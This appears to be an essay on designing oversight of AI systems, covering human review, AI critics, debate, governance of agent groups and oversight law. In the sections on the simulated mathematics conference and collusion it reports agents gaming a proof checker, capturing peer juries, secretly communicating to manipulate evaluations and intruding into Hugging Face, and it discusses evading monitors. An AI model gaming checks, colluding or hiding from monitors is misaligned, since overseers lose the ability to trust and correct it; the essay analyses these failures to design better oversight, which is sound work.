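Routing worked better in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), where the task was to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI checker was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority of unaided people on 80.6%. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so using people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The AI's confidence was therefore low on cases where people were more accurate, which is the second condition for complementarity.

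They also compared nine kinds of AI help on those difficult sentences. Accuracy clearly improved only when people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Help that combined the verdict with reasoning or a confidence score made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

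Routing cases to people who had this evidence raised the combination's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The evidence then made no detectable difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence did harm. An office would therefore need to retest the AI help it gives reviewers as they gain experience.

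*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from combining human and AI judgement on a broader set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9% and the best combination 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also found that splitting up a task can leave out the question the task was meant to answer. When the AI divided up conversations that might be deceptive, it produced questions about their subject, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

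Pooling human and AI judgements avoids having to choose between them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, on 2,133 written cases. They scored each diagnosis by its place on a list and the past accuracy of the list's source. Mixed groups diagnosed more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time.

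The models are now old, but other offices could copy the method's advantages. The physicians knew the subject and answered without seeing the models' diagnoses. The open-ended question probably helped too. There are many possible wrong diagnoses, so agreement between a physician and a model is good evidence that they are right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the only choices are to approve or block.

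### When the person answers first and also has the last word

In many workplaces, the person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when this achieves complementarity, meaning that the combination is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. If the person never departs from an answer on which both agreed, this happens exactly when people who disagree with the AI are right more often than wrong, both when they keep their own answer and when they switch to the AI's.

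They applied this test to seven medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The clinicians and AI achieved complementarity in three. In a study of bowel lesions, when endoscopists disagreed with the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times if they kept their own answer, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times if they switched. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, while the AI alone scored 73%.

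In a study of knee scans, radiologists who disagreed with the AI were right 46 times and wrong 21 times when they switched to its answer, but right 202 times and wrong 238 times when they kept their own. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%. Campagner and colleagues call this the dominance trap, and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. The knee study's figures point instead to too little reliance on the AI, since the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements. In the other three failures, people also wrongly kept their own answer far more often than they wrongly switched.

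Answering first therefore seems to protect people's independence, but it doesn't make them good at judging who is right when they disagree with the AI. An office could keep the person's and the AI's answers separate and give disagreements to a third reviewer, who has no earlier answer to defend. None of these studies tested that arrangement. It would also take more human work than routing, because a person would have to judge every case. Jain and colleagues' method needed people for only 15% of the sentences, although the researchers first had people judge all of them to set the threshold.

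### Measuring corrections

An office that can't have people judge every case should still have them judge some of the cases where the AI is confident. Routing by confidence sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about, so nobody would notice if the AI began to make confident mistakes. A random sample of confident approvals, judged by people who haven't seen the AI's verdict, would show whether that was happening.

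The office should also record each person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. Once the right answers are known, these records show how often people corrected the AI and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If the office keeps only the final decisions, it can't tell a person who independently agrees with the AI from one who copies it.

Planted errors give a more direct measure if the office chooses ones that its AI reviewer has already missed. If the AI misses 20% of bad proposals, 200 ordinary planted proposals would contain only about 40 of its misses. That is too few to reliably detect a fall in people's catch rate from 36% to 21%, the size of the change Shi and colleagues found. With 200 of the AI's misses for each group, the office could compare reviewers who have AI help with reviewers who don't. It should assign people to the groups at random.

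## Separating the AI systems that propose, criticise and decide

In the experiments on combined judgement, AI help often made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, because they followed its answer. An institution can instead give people criticism of the answer. One AI system makes a proposal, another looks for faults in it, and a person or a third system decides.

A separate critic can help a weak judge because confirming one fault is often easier than assessing a whole proposal. Suppose an AI system rewrites 2,000 lines of a hospital's dosing software, more than a pharmacist can check. If a critic reports that one line treats a child's weight in pounds as kilograms, which would more than double the dose, the pharmacist can confirm the error in minutes.

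The review office shows how much time this could save. Its single reviewer raised 135 objections, 40 of them right and 95 wrong. Suppose an AI critic has the same record and a person checks each objection, judging 90% of them correctly. The person reads 135 objections instead of 1,000 proposals. The office then stops 36 bad proposals instead of 40, so misses rise from 10 to 14, but it blocks about 10 good proposals instead of 95. The person can't make up for faults the critic never mentions, so how far the office can trust a proposal that drew no objection depends on the critic's record.

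In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

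### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed making criticism a contest. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either, and training rewards the winner. In the version that breaks arguments into parts, a debate about the dosing software could go like this:

1. The proposer claims that the new code never raises a dose above the safe maximum.
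2. The critic disputes this, so the proposer splits the claim into parts that would together establish it: doses stay safe for adults, for children and for patients with kidney disease.
3. The critic picks the part it considers false, the one about children. The proposer splits that part into claims about the formula, the rounding and the recorded weights, and the critic picks the weights.
4. The dispute is now about whether the hospital records weight in kilograms. The judge looks at a record and declares a winner.

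The judge reads only the single step that the debate ends on. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the part in dispute, ten rounds are enough to reach a single step. The proposer can't safely hide a false step anywhere, because the critic can lead the debate to it.

Irving and colleagues described the benefit using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify one AI system's written proof for any problem in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be far larger than NP.

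This result assumes the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions. The judge must decide the final point correctly and notice when a claim doesn't follow from its parts. A judge who gets 2% of those intermediate checks wrong will get at least one wrong in 18% of ten-round debates. Consistent biases are more dangerous than random slips, since training would teach both debaters to exploit them. If the judge has confirmation bias, for example, the debater who argues for what the judge already believes has an advantage, whether or not that belief is right.

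### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The theory also assumes that an honest critic can find the false step. In *Debate Update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how this can fail. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that must contain an error, but neither side can locate it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, yet be unable to find any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number is prime because it has no factor in any of twenty ranges that together cover every possible factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of the twenty claims is false but not which one. If only one is false and the honest debater guesses which to challenge, they will pick a true claim 95% of the time and lose. The judge could run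 the quick test here, but harder questions may have no such test.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with different rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover still splits its claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to say which part is false. The prover then picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

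In the example, the estimator could give each of the twenty claims a probability of 95%. If it treats them as independent, the chance that all twenty are true is 36%, so the main claim looks doubtful even though nobody has found the flaw. To win, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. If the prover doesn't know where the false claim is either, it can't choose a better estimate.

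Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all twenty of its steps to be true is unstable. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 98%, but at 95% per step it falls to 36%. An honest debater with such an argument could lose because of small errors that nobody can settle one at a time. A conclusion that rests on several separate lines of evidence is more likely to be stable. It is not yet known how many important questions have stable arguments, and safety arguments that need every safeguard to work may not be stable.

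### How well people and weaker models judge debates

In a small test in the 2018 paper, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them, with only one arguing for the correct digit.

Later experiments used questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debates between AI models raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for weaker AI judges. These gains exaggerate the value of adding an opposing debater, because judges without a debate saw none of the text, and even a single adviser would have given them some information about it.

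Michael and colleagues (2023) made the fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with people as debaters. Judges were right 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Adding an opponent to make it a debate raised this to 84%. Short debates may not be enough, however, as Parrish and colleagues (2022) reported no benefit from two-turn debates on a similar reading task.

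Debate has weaker support when the judge has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate with weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On every task, debate beat a single adviser who was assigned a side at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but this comparison gave mixed results when everyone had the same information. Overseers of very capable AI systems will often have all the information but be unable to follow it.

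How much debate helps also depends on the judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found that people judging factual claims about Covid-19 were 10% more accurate with two AI advisers arguing opposite sides than with one. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more to correct.

The AI models in these experiments were far weaker than those of late 2026, and some experiments used human debaters. None of the debaters had a reason to mislead the judge other than to win the debate.

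### Drexler's open agency

A debate settles one question, but building a factory or developing a drug takes months of planning, action and checking. Drexler, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed the open agency model, which divides such work among many AI systems. People state the goal in a prompt, and generative models produce several different plans. Separate models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Other AI systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan.

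Drexler contrasted this with a unitary agent, a single system that makes its own plans and acts on them. A unitary agent may not disclose its plans and may resist changes to its goals. In an open agency, the planner must write out its plan for others to execute, and people can reject a badly explained plan. The planner also has no continuing task, since people discard most of its plans.

The model limits how much damage one mistake can do. An agent with a $5,000 budget for ordering parts can waste only $5,000 of the factory's money. But the limit applies to each agent, so a hundred agents acting on the same bad plan could waste $500,000. A plan can also be easy to read without showing what it will do, as with the earlier request to run "python3 setup.py".

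Drexler described language models as generators of text that do not seek goals. That is less true now that companies train models to pursue tasks over many steps. He also stressed that his proposal describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. An organisation could therefore fill every role with copies of one model and get clear plans and limited budgets but no independent criticism.

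### Counting silent errors

In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) built a system that separates roles within a single decision and tested it on appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve a treatment. The system has nine kinds of operation, including gathering evidence, checking rules, challenging a draft decision and reflecting on whether the challenge has merit. A final operation reads the record and decides how much human review the case needs. Decisions in clear cases take effect, and people check a 10% sample of them. In other cases, the software can't carry out the decision until a person has reviewed it.

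Seck counted silent errors, which are wrong decisions that take effect without any signal that a person should review them. This measure is useful to an institution that expects mistakes, because a system that is often wrong but refers the right decisions to a person may be safer than a more accurate one that never refers any.

The test had only 11 cases, all from one field, and Seck selected them to expose the weaknesses that the system was designed to fix. Seck reports that the new system got 10 right with 0 silent errors, while two ordinary ways of prompting a model got 6 and 5 right, with 5 and 6 silent errors. But the paper's case-by-case table marks 9, 5 and 4 decisions as right, which would make the silent errors 0, 6 and 7.

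The new system's record of zero silent errors is also less impressive than it looks. According to the table, the system sent 7 of the 11 cases to a person, including both of its mistakes. Seven cases picked at random would have included both mistakes 38% of the time. The ordinary methods had no way to request a review, so all their mistakes were silent. Sending 7 random cases to a person would have cut their silent errors to between 2 and 3 on average. The new system was right on all 4 cases it did not send to a person, but with so few cases its true error rate on such decisions could plausibly be as high as 53%.

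In one case, a patient wanted surgery at two levels of the spine, but only one level met the insurer's criteria. The system's first draft correctly approved only that level. The challenge operation then disputed this decision, and the system wrongly changed it to approve both. A second challenge left the disagreement unresolved, so the system sent the case to a person, which stopped the wrong decision from taking effect.

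In another case, one of the ordinary methods produced a long plan correctly stating that the criteria were not met, then approved the treatment anyway. A separate checker could catch this kind of error without medical knowledge by comparing the decision with the plan.

### Rules and sanctions for groups of AI agents

Anthropic's red team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, expects some human institutions to become agent-only because agents will be faster or cheaper. It also warns that interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well. Checking each agent separately would not be enough, because pricing agents that each try to maximise their owner's profit can end up keeping prices high together without being told to collude.

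*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing such groups with explicit public rules. Each rule states who it applies to, what they must or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. For example, a rule might forbid pricing agents from agreeing prices with one another while they sell in the same market, with the penalty of losing access to that market for a day. The paper compares training and prompting to norms, which don't specify a penalty.

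A governance graph sets out the consequences. Each point in the graph is a status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and each arrow is a condition for moving an agent from one status to another. Agents that comply for long enough can return to active status. A monitor called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, such as action logs and messages, and a Controller imposes the sanctions. With only two statuses, active and suspended, the rules are easy to understand, but a minor pricing oddity brings the same penalty as a cartel. More statuses allow milder responses but are harder to set correctly.

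The theory is that an agent will comply if the sanction *S* is larger than its gain *g* from breaking the rule. This is enough only if the Oracle never makes a mistake. If it catches a share *c* of violations and wrongly accuses a share *f* of compliant agents, breaking the rule raises the expected sanction by (*c* − *f*)*S*. The sanction must therefore satisfy

*S* > *g* / (*c* − *f*).

If the Oracle is as good as the office's reviewer, catching 80% of colluding agents and wrongly accusing 10% of honest ones, the sanction has to be about 1.4 times the gain from colluding. If agents hide their agreements in innocent-looking messages and the Oracle catches only 30%, the sanction has to be 5 times the gain, and wrongly accused agents face it too.

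A fine may also mean nothing to an AI agent. Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that operators can copy or replace agents, which weakens reputation and punishment. Törnberg would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent. Suspension is more dependable than a fine, since an agent without market access can't trade, whatever its goals.

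Whoever runs the Oracle and the Controller needs checking as well. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) simulates a society of agents belonging to three organisations. One organisation runs the guard that blocks forbidden actions, keeps the only log and judges every complaint. It lets its own agents past the guard, deletes their offences from the log and files a false accusation against a rival's agent every four hours of simulated time. Clear rules give no protection against such an organisation, because it controls all the evidence. Giving each of these jobs to a different organisation would at least mean that several had to collude to cheat.

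Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, applies the same economic reasoning inside a single AI system. Chai aims to make bad behaviour disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, not to rule it out. In the proposed design, five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, compete for computing power. If the exploration module invents a fact that contradicts the knowledge module's records, it loses resources in later rounds, so honesty becomes the better strategy. People decide which modules exist, set the initial strength of their influence on each other, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module's share of resources falling towards zero. Chai does not test the design, and the example works only when the knowledge module's records are right. Chai also concedes that the modules could settle on bland answers that use few resources and help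 nobody.

### Principles for machine science

Törnberg develops seven principles for institutions of AI agents and applies them to scientific research by machines. The principles cover shared contributions, authority that others can challenge, separate functions, independent judgement, criticism and correction, human direction, and revision of the rules.

Agents can write papers far faster than anyone can review them, so Törnberg suggests that operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them when they submit. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator has to supply three for every paper it submits. This also rewards careless reviewing, so someone has to check the reviews.

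Journals have usually made a single decision about whether a finding is sound and whether it deserves attention. Törnberg would separate the two questions, so that a dull but correct result can enter the record and a striking claim isn't judged more leniently. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and would record their assessments before seeing anyone else's. Publication would be provisional, and the record would link each correction to the later papers that relied on the faulty result. People would choose the research goals and decide which risks are acceptable, while the agents would choose their methods.

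These are proposals, and Törnberg says that rules made for people may not work for agents. Researchers could test this by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, which is hardly possible with human societies. Törnberg runs an experimental journal, MoltJournal, that applies several of the principles, but reports no results from it.

### The simulated mathematics conference

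Google DeepMind's simulated conference experiment is the clearest case of AI critics who were right but had no effect. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that quotes DeepMind's paper at length, describes 100 agents working on 71 open problems. A program checked their proofs, and a shared library showed every successful submission to everyone. Agents could also report "bugs or grievances" through a private feedback channel.

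According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The theorem's wording stayed the same, and the checker accepted the proof. The library then automatically published the fraudulent proofs as examples of good technique. Within 85 minutes of the simulation's start, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

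Nine of the 100 agents cheated freely, and another five refused at first but joined in as rivals took the remaining problems. Twenty-four objected. One, tbreak reports, told its peers that they had been "swindled", filed complaints and declared a boycott. Another reproduced the bug, refused to use it and quit. Several proposed changes to the checker that would have detected redefined symbols. The other 62 agents never noticed anything wrong.

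The reporting channel collected accurate complaints, and at least one included a diagnosis and a repair. But Import AI notes that nobody actively monitored the channel, and *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), from the analyst blog Frontier, says people read the complaints only after the event. The objectors could not remove a proof, pause the library or make anyone else do so.

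Occasional human checks would probably not have been enough. The cheating used up the problems in about half an hour, so someone who checked the channel hourly would have had only an even chance of looking in time, and would then have had to understand the complaint. A majority vote would have failed too, because 76 agents either cheated or noticed nothing. An automatic rule could have worked, such as freezing the library when three agents independently challenge the same proof. The rule would need a quick way to dismiss false complaints, or cheats could use it to block honest work.

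DeepMind has since tested agents that can punish each other. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes the follow-up paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, which reports more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without governance, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, but with governance, juries of agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent. However, a coordinated coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries and expel honest members.

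Simple probability helps explain the danger at one half. Suppose the institution draws each jury at random from a large group, honest jurors always vote correctly, and coalition members always vote together. The table shows how often the coalition holds a majority.

| Coalition's share of all agents | Controls a jury of 5 | Controls a jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
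| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries protect honest agents while the coalition is a minority and harm them once it is a majority, as Condorcet's result would predict. The coalition can also grow by expelling honest agents, so controlling even a few juries may be enough to start a takeover. In DeepMind's simulations, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better, presumably because a coalition could not fill them through numbers alone.

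### Critics that share blind spots or collude

All these arrangements need critics that can detect a fault and will report it. A critic trained in much the same way as the proposer may fail at either.

AI debaters can miss the same error without any bad intent. A debater trying to win still can't point out an error it doesn't recognise, so the judge gets no warning when both sides accept the same false claim. Discussion can also suppress correct minority opinions, which happened in 24% to 38% of cases when Gu and colleagues tested groups of AI agents on 3,600 medical cases, according to Seck. Törnberg's rule of recording assessments separately would preserve those opinions.

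A critic from the same model family can still be useful. OpenAI built its code critic from GPT-4, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT answers that human raters had marked as flawless. Looking for faults is a different task from writing an answer, and a model can be trained to do it better. But a critic from the same family is likely to miss errors that both models learned, such as a false claim about how a drug works.

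An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 makes collusion harder to dismiss. As Törnberg recounts, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* shows one agent justifying its part in the attack by noting that its peers were doing the same.

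Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of these agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. At the simulated conference, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents objected. The two cases differ in many ways, including the models, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that the mathematicians were rivals who lost problems to the cheats and had an obvious place to complain, while the OpenAI agents could all gain from the same deception. If so, giving agents opposed rewards matters more than giving their roles different names, which supports the basic idea of debate.

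Even the OpenAI agents sometimes restrained each other. When one proposed using compromised access to email a real person, another vetoed the plan as "social engineering" and the first obeyed. But an institution can't rely on agents to veto each other's plans spontaneously. It can reward critics only for faults that somebody else confirms, and block any channel the critic and the proposer could use to bargain. It can also plant known faults in proposals, tell the critic that some of the proposals come from a copy of itself and others from a rival model, and compare how many faults it reports in each group. This would reveal a critic that is lenient towards its copies, unless the critic could tell which faults were planted.

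## Rules that assume overseers will fail

Many laws let a public agency use an AI system for serious decisions as long as a person has the final say. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that take this approach. Of these, 20 restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may depart from the system's advice, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume, without evidence, that people can oversee these systems, and so make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt.

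### How a reviewer can legitimise a flawed system

Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system gave them an incorrect match. The system's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives because they put such a system into use.

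Arithmetic supports this view. Suppose the system produces 1,000 matches, 960 of them wrong, and a checker as good as the review office's reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. The checker confirms 192 wrong matches and 36 right ones, so 84% of the confirmed matches are wrong. If a second, independent checker also had to confirm each match, 54% would still be wrong. To reduce that share to 5%, a single checker would have to catch 99.8% of the wrong matches.

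Courts have relied on human judgement in the same way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences. Judges also probably can't limit the score's influence as the court imagined. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk than to other considerations.

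Even if a reviewer corrected every error in a city's facial recognition system, the city would still have to decide whether its police should track people's faces at all. Green expects good error correction to make that question harder to raise.

Green's evidence comes mostly from people using predictions such as risk scores, but it doesn't show that human review never helps. The office's reviewer made a real difference to a system that was right 95% of the time, but the same reviewer could not have made Detroit's system safe. An agency can find out which case applies to its own system only by testing.

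### What Green would require instead

Green proposes institutional oversight, which requires an agency that wants to use a system to justify it first in a public report. The proposal rules out some uses however accurate the system is, and Green would include police use of facial recognition among them. For other uses, the agency must assess how far the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the system is, given the stakes. A trustworthy system has passed rigorous tests, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development process.

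| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, with the system's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | The system decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the system's help only if tests show a benefit |

Where people will work with the system, the agency must also show that they decide better with it than without it, and that reviewers can perform the oversight the agency has promised. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on lay people, which are quick and cheap, and then testing the officials who will do the job. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring, for instance by checking whether officials override the system more often for one racial group than for another.

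The agency cannot use the system until the public or an elected body has approved the report. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council decides after a public report and a public meeting. State and federal agencies could use the notice-and-comment procedure, in which they publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

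Laux sees much merit in this but warns that it works best where people agree on what a good outcome is. Almost everyone wants fewer deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a report that presents a system as proven fair may create an illusion of certainty. If the agency runs the tests itself and chooses easy cases, a council's approval could also legitimise a bad system, just as a human reviewer can. Somebody independent should therefore choose the cases.

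### Trust through institutionalised distrust

Laux's own proposal starts from distrust of the overseers. It borrows from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who in 2000 described a "paradox of democracy" in which citizens can trust their government because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers give people some protection if an official proves untrustworthy. The criminologist John Braithwaite made a similar argument in 1998 about juries, whose twelve members "institutionalize distrust that some jurors are corruptible."

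Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they learned that a human was in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively, so Laux wants institutions to build trust by making oversight trustworthy.

Laux sorts the possible failures into four categories, according to whether the overseer takes part in the decision or reviews it afterwards.

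| | First-degree overseers | Second-degree overseers |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of competence** | A: a caseworker can't tell a wrong risk score from a right one | B: an auditor lacks the statistics to detect bias |
| **Wrong incentives** | C: a caseworker's bonus depends on clearing files quickly | D: an auditor wants to be hired again by the company it audits |

The two kinds of overseer may need different training. A doctor who uses a medical AI system must know medicine, while the person auditing that system may need advanced statistics more. Laux also suspects that an untrained auditor settling a disagreement between a doctor and an AI will be more prone to automation bias than an untrained person in the doctor's position. In one study, lay people followed advice more when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but this preference was weaker when they were choosing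 between the algorithm's advice and their own judgement.

### The six principles

Sztompka listed twelve democratic principles that institutionalise distrust, and Laux condensed them into six for AI oversight. The table shows the effects Laux expects. A plus means the principle helps, a minus means it does harm, a question mark means the effect is very uncertain, and a dash means the principle does not apply.

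| Principle | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | + | + | + | + |
| Periodical mandates | – | minus? | – | + |
| Collective decisions | +? | +? | + | + |
| Limited competence of institutions | – | +? | – | + |
| Justiciability and accountability | + | + | + | + |
| Transparency | + | + | + | + |

These are predictions from democratic theory, and the six principles have little direct experimental support. Experiments have tested individual reviewers, kinds of AI help and ways of combining votes, but they have not compared agencies that rotate their auditors or publish their reviewers' error rates with similar agencies that don't. The plus signs are therefore best read as reasons to try a rule and measure the results.

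Justification requires an institution to show that its overseers are competent and that their incentives don't distort their work. It serves all four cells, but it can turn into paperwork. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but can't in practice judge independently. The paper recommends that organisations measure reviewers' capacity by the time they spend on each case, the share of planted errors they catch, and how often they override the system or escalate a case.

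The share of planted errors caught is probably the most useful of these measures. The review office's reviewer blocks 135 proposals in 1,000, and someone who blocked 135 at random would have the same override rate but catch only about 7 of the 50 bad ones. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with the system as a sign of rubber-stamping, but a low override rate may mean only that the system is good, and such guidance could push reviewers into pointless overrides.

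Collective decisions mainly address bad incentives, because several people are harder to bribe or pressure than one. They may also improve competence if individual biases cancel out. But a group can become more extreme than its members or amplify their errors, and the outcome depends heavily on the voting rule, as the arithmetic for the review office showed.

Laux uses "limited competence of institutions" to mean limits on their powers. Oversight bodies tend to expand, so several bodies should check one another instead of one holding all the authority. This addresses incentives among second-degree overseers. Competing on technical skill might also make the bodies more competent. Laux's example of useful rivalry is aviation, where Airbus built aircraft whose automation can override the pilot, while Boeing let the pilot override the automation. Limiting powers can do harm if it moves decisions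 from a skilled body to a less skilled one. Competition could also reward leniency, since a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer one that finds few problems.

Justiciability and accountability let people who are harmed challenge a decision through a complaint, an appeal or a court. Laux also considers making overseers liable when they fail through intent or negligence, as doctors already are. That gives everyone in the table a reason to take care, but it could encourage needless blocking, because a reviewer who is liable for misses but not for false alarms has good reason to block anything that looks slightly odd. Liability for front-line staff could also bring back the scapegoating that Green objects to. Green would blame them less when nobody had shown that the job was possible.

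Transparency covers the oversight as well as the AI system. An agency would disclose, in terms lay people can follow, whether a human really takes part, which AI tools help the overseers, and how the overseers performed in tests. Publishing the planted test cases would spoil the tests, because reviewers would recognise them. Giving reviewers more information isn't always better. Green cites an experiment in which making a model more transparent left people less able to detect and correct its errors.

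### Rotating auditors without losing their expertise

Periodical mandates limit how long an auditor may serve the same client. A developer that can choose its auditor can reward a mild report with another contract, and the auditor may come to serve the developer's interests. Laux expects rotation to reduce this kind of capture. But new auditors need time to learn the system, and rotation removes them just as they become good at auditing it.

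The following numbers are invented, on the assumption that an auditor finds more serious faults with experience but reports a smaller share of them as the relationship with the client becomes closer.

| Year in post | Faults found | Share of these reported | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 95% | 62% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
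| 6 | 80% | 60% | 48% |

Replacing the auditor every year exposes an average of 50% of faults. Terms of three, four or five years all expose about 60%. By the sixth year, an auditor reports fewer faults than a beginner would.

Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence. If the agency in this example accepts only auditors who already have the skill of someone in their second year, auditors serving three-year terms reveal 69% of faults. The entry requirement therefore improves the result far more than fine-tuning the term does. But if it leaves only two qualified firms, each knows that it will get the client back after the other's term and is again tempted to be lenient.

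An agency could weaken that temptation by choosing the auditor itself instead of letting the developer choose. It could also have each new auditor re-examine some of the previous auditor's files, which would make hiding a fault riskier.

### A benefits agency with 1,000 proposals

Suppose the review office belongs to a public agency that pays benefits, and the AI system proposes to stop payments to 1,000 people who no longer seem eligible. It is wrong about 50 of them. One caseworker reviews every proposal and makes the usual mistakes, so 10 people wrongly lose their benefits, and 95 people who aren't eligible keep theirs.

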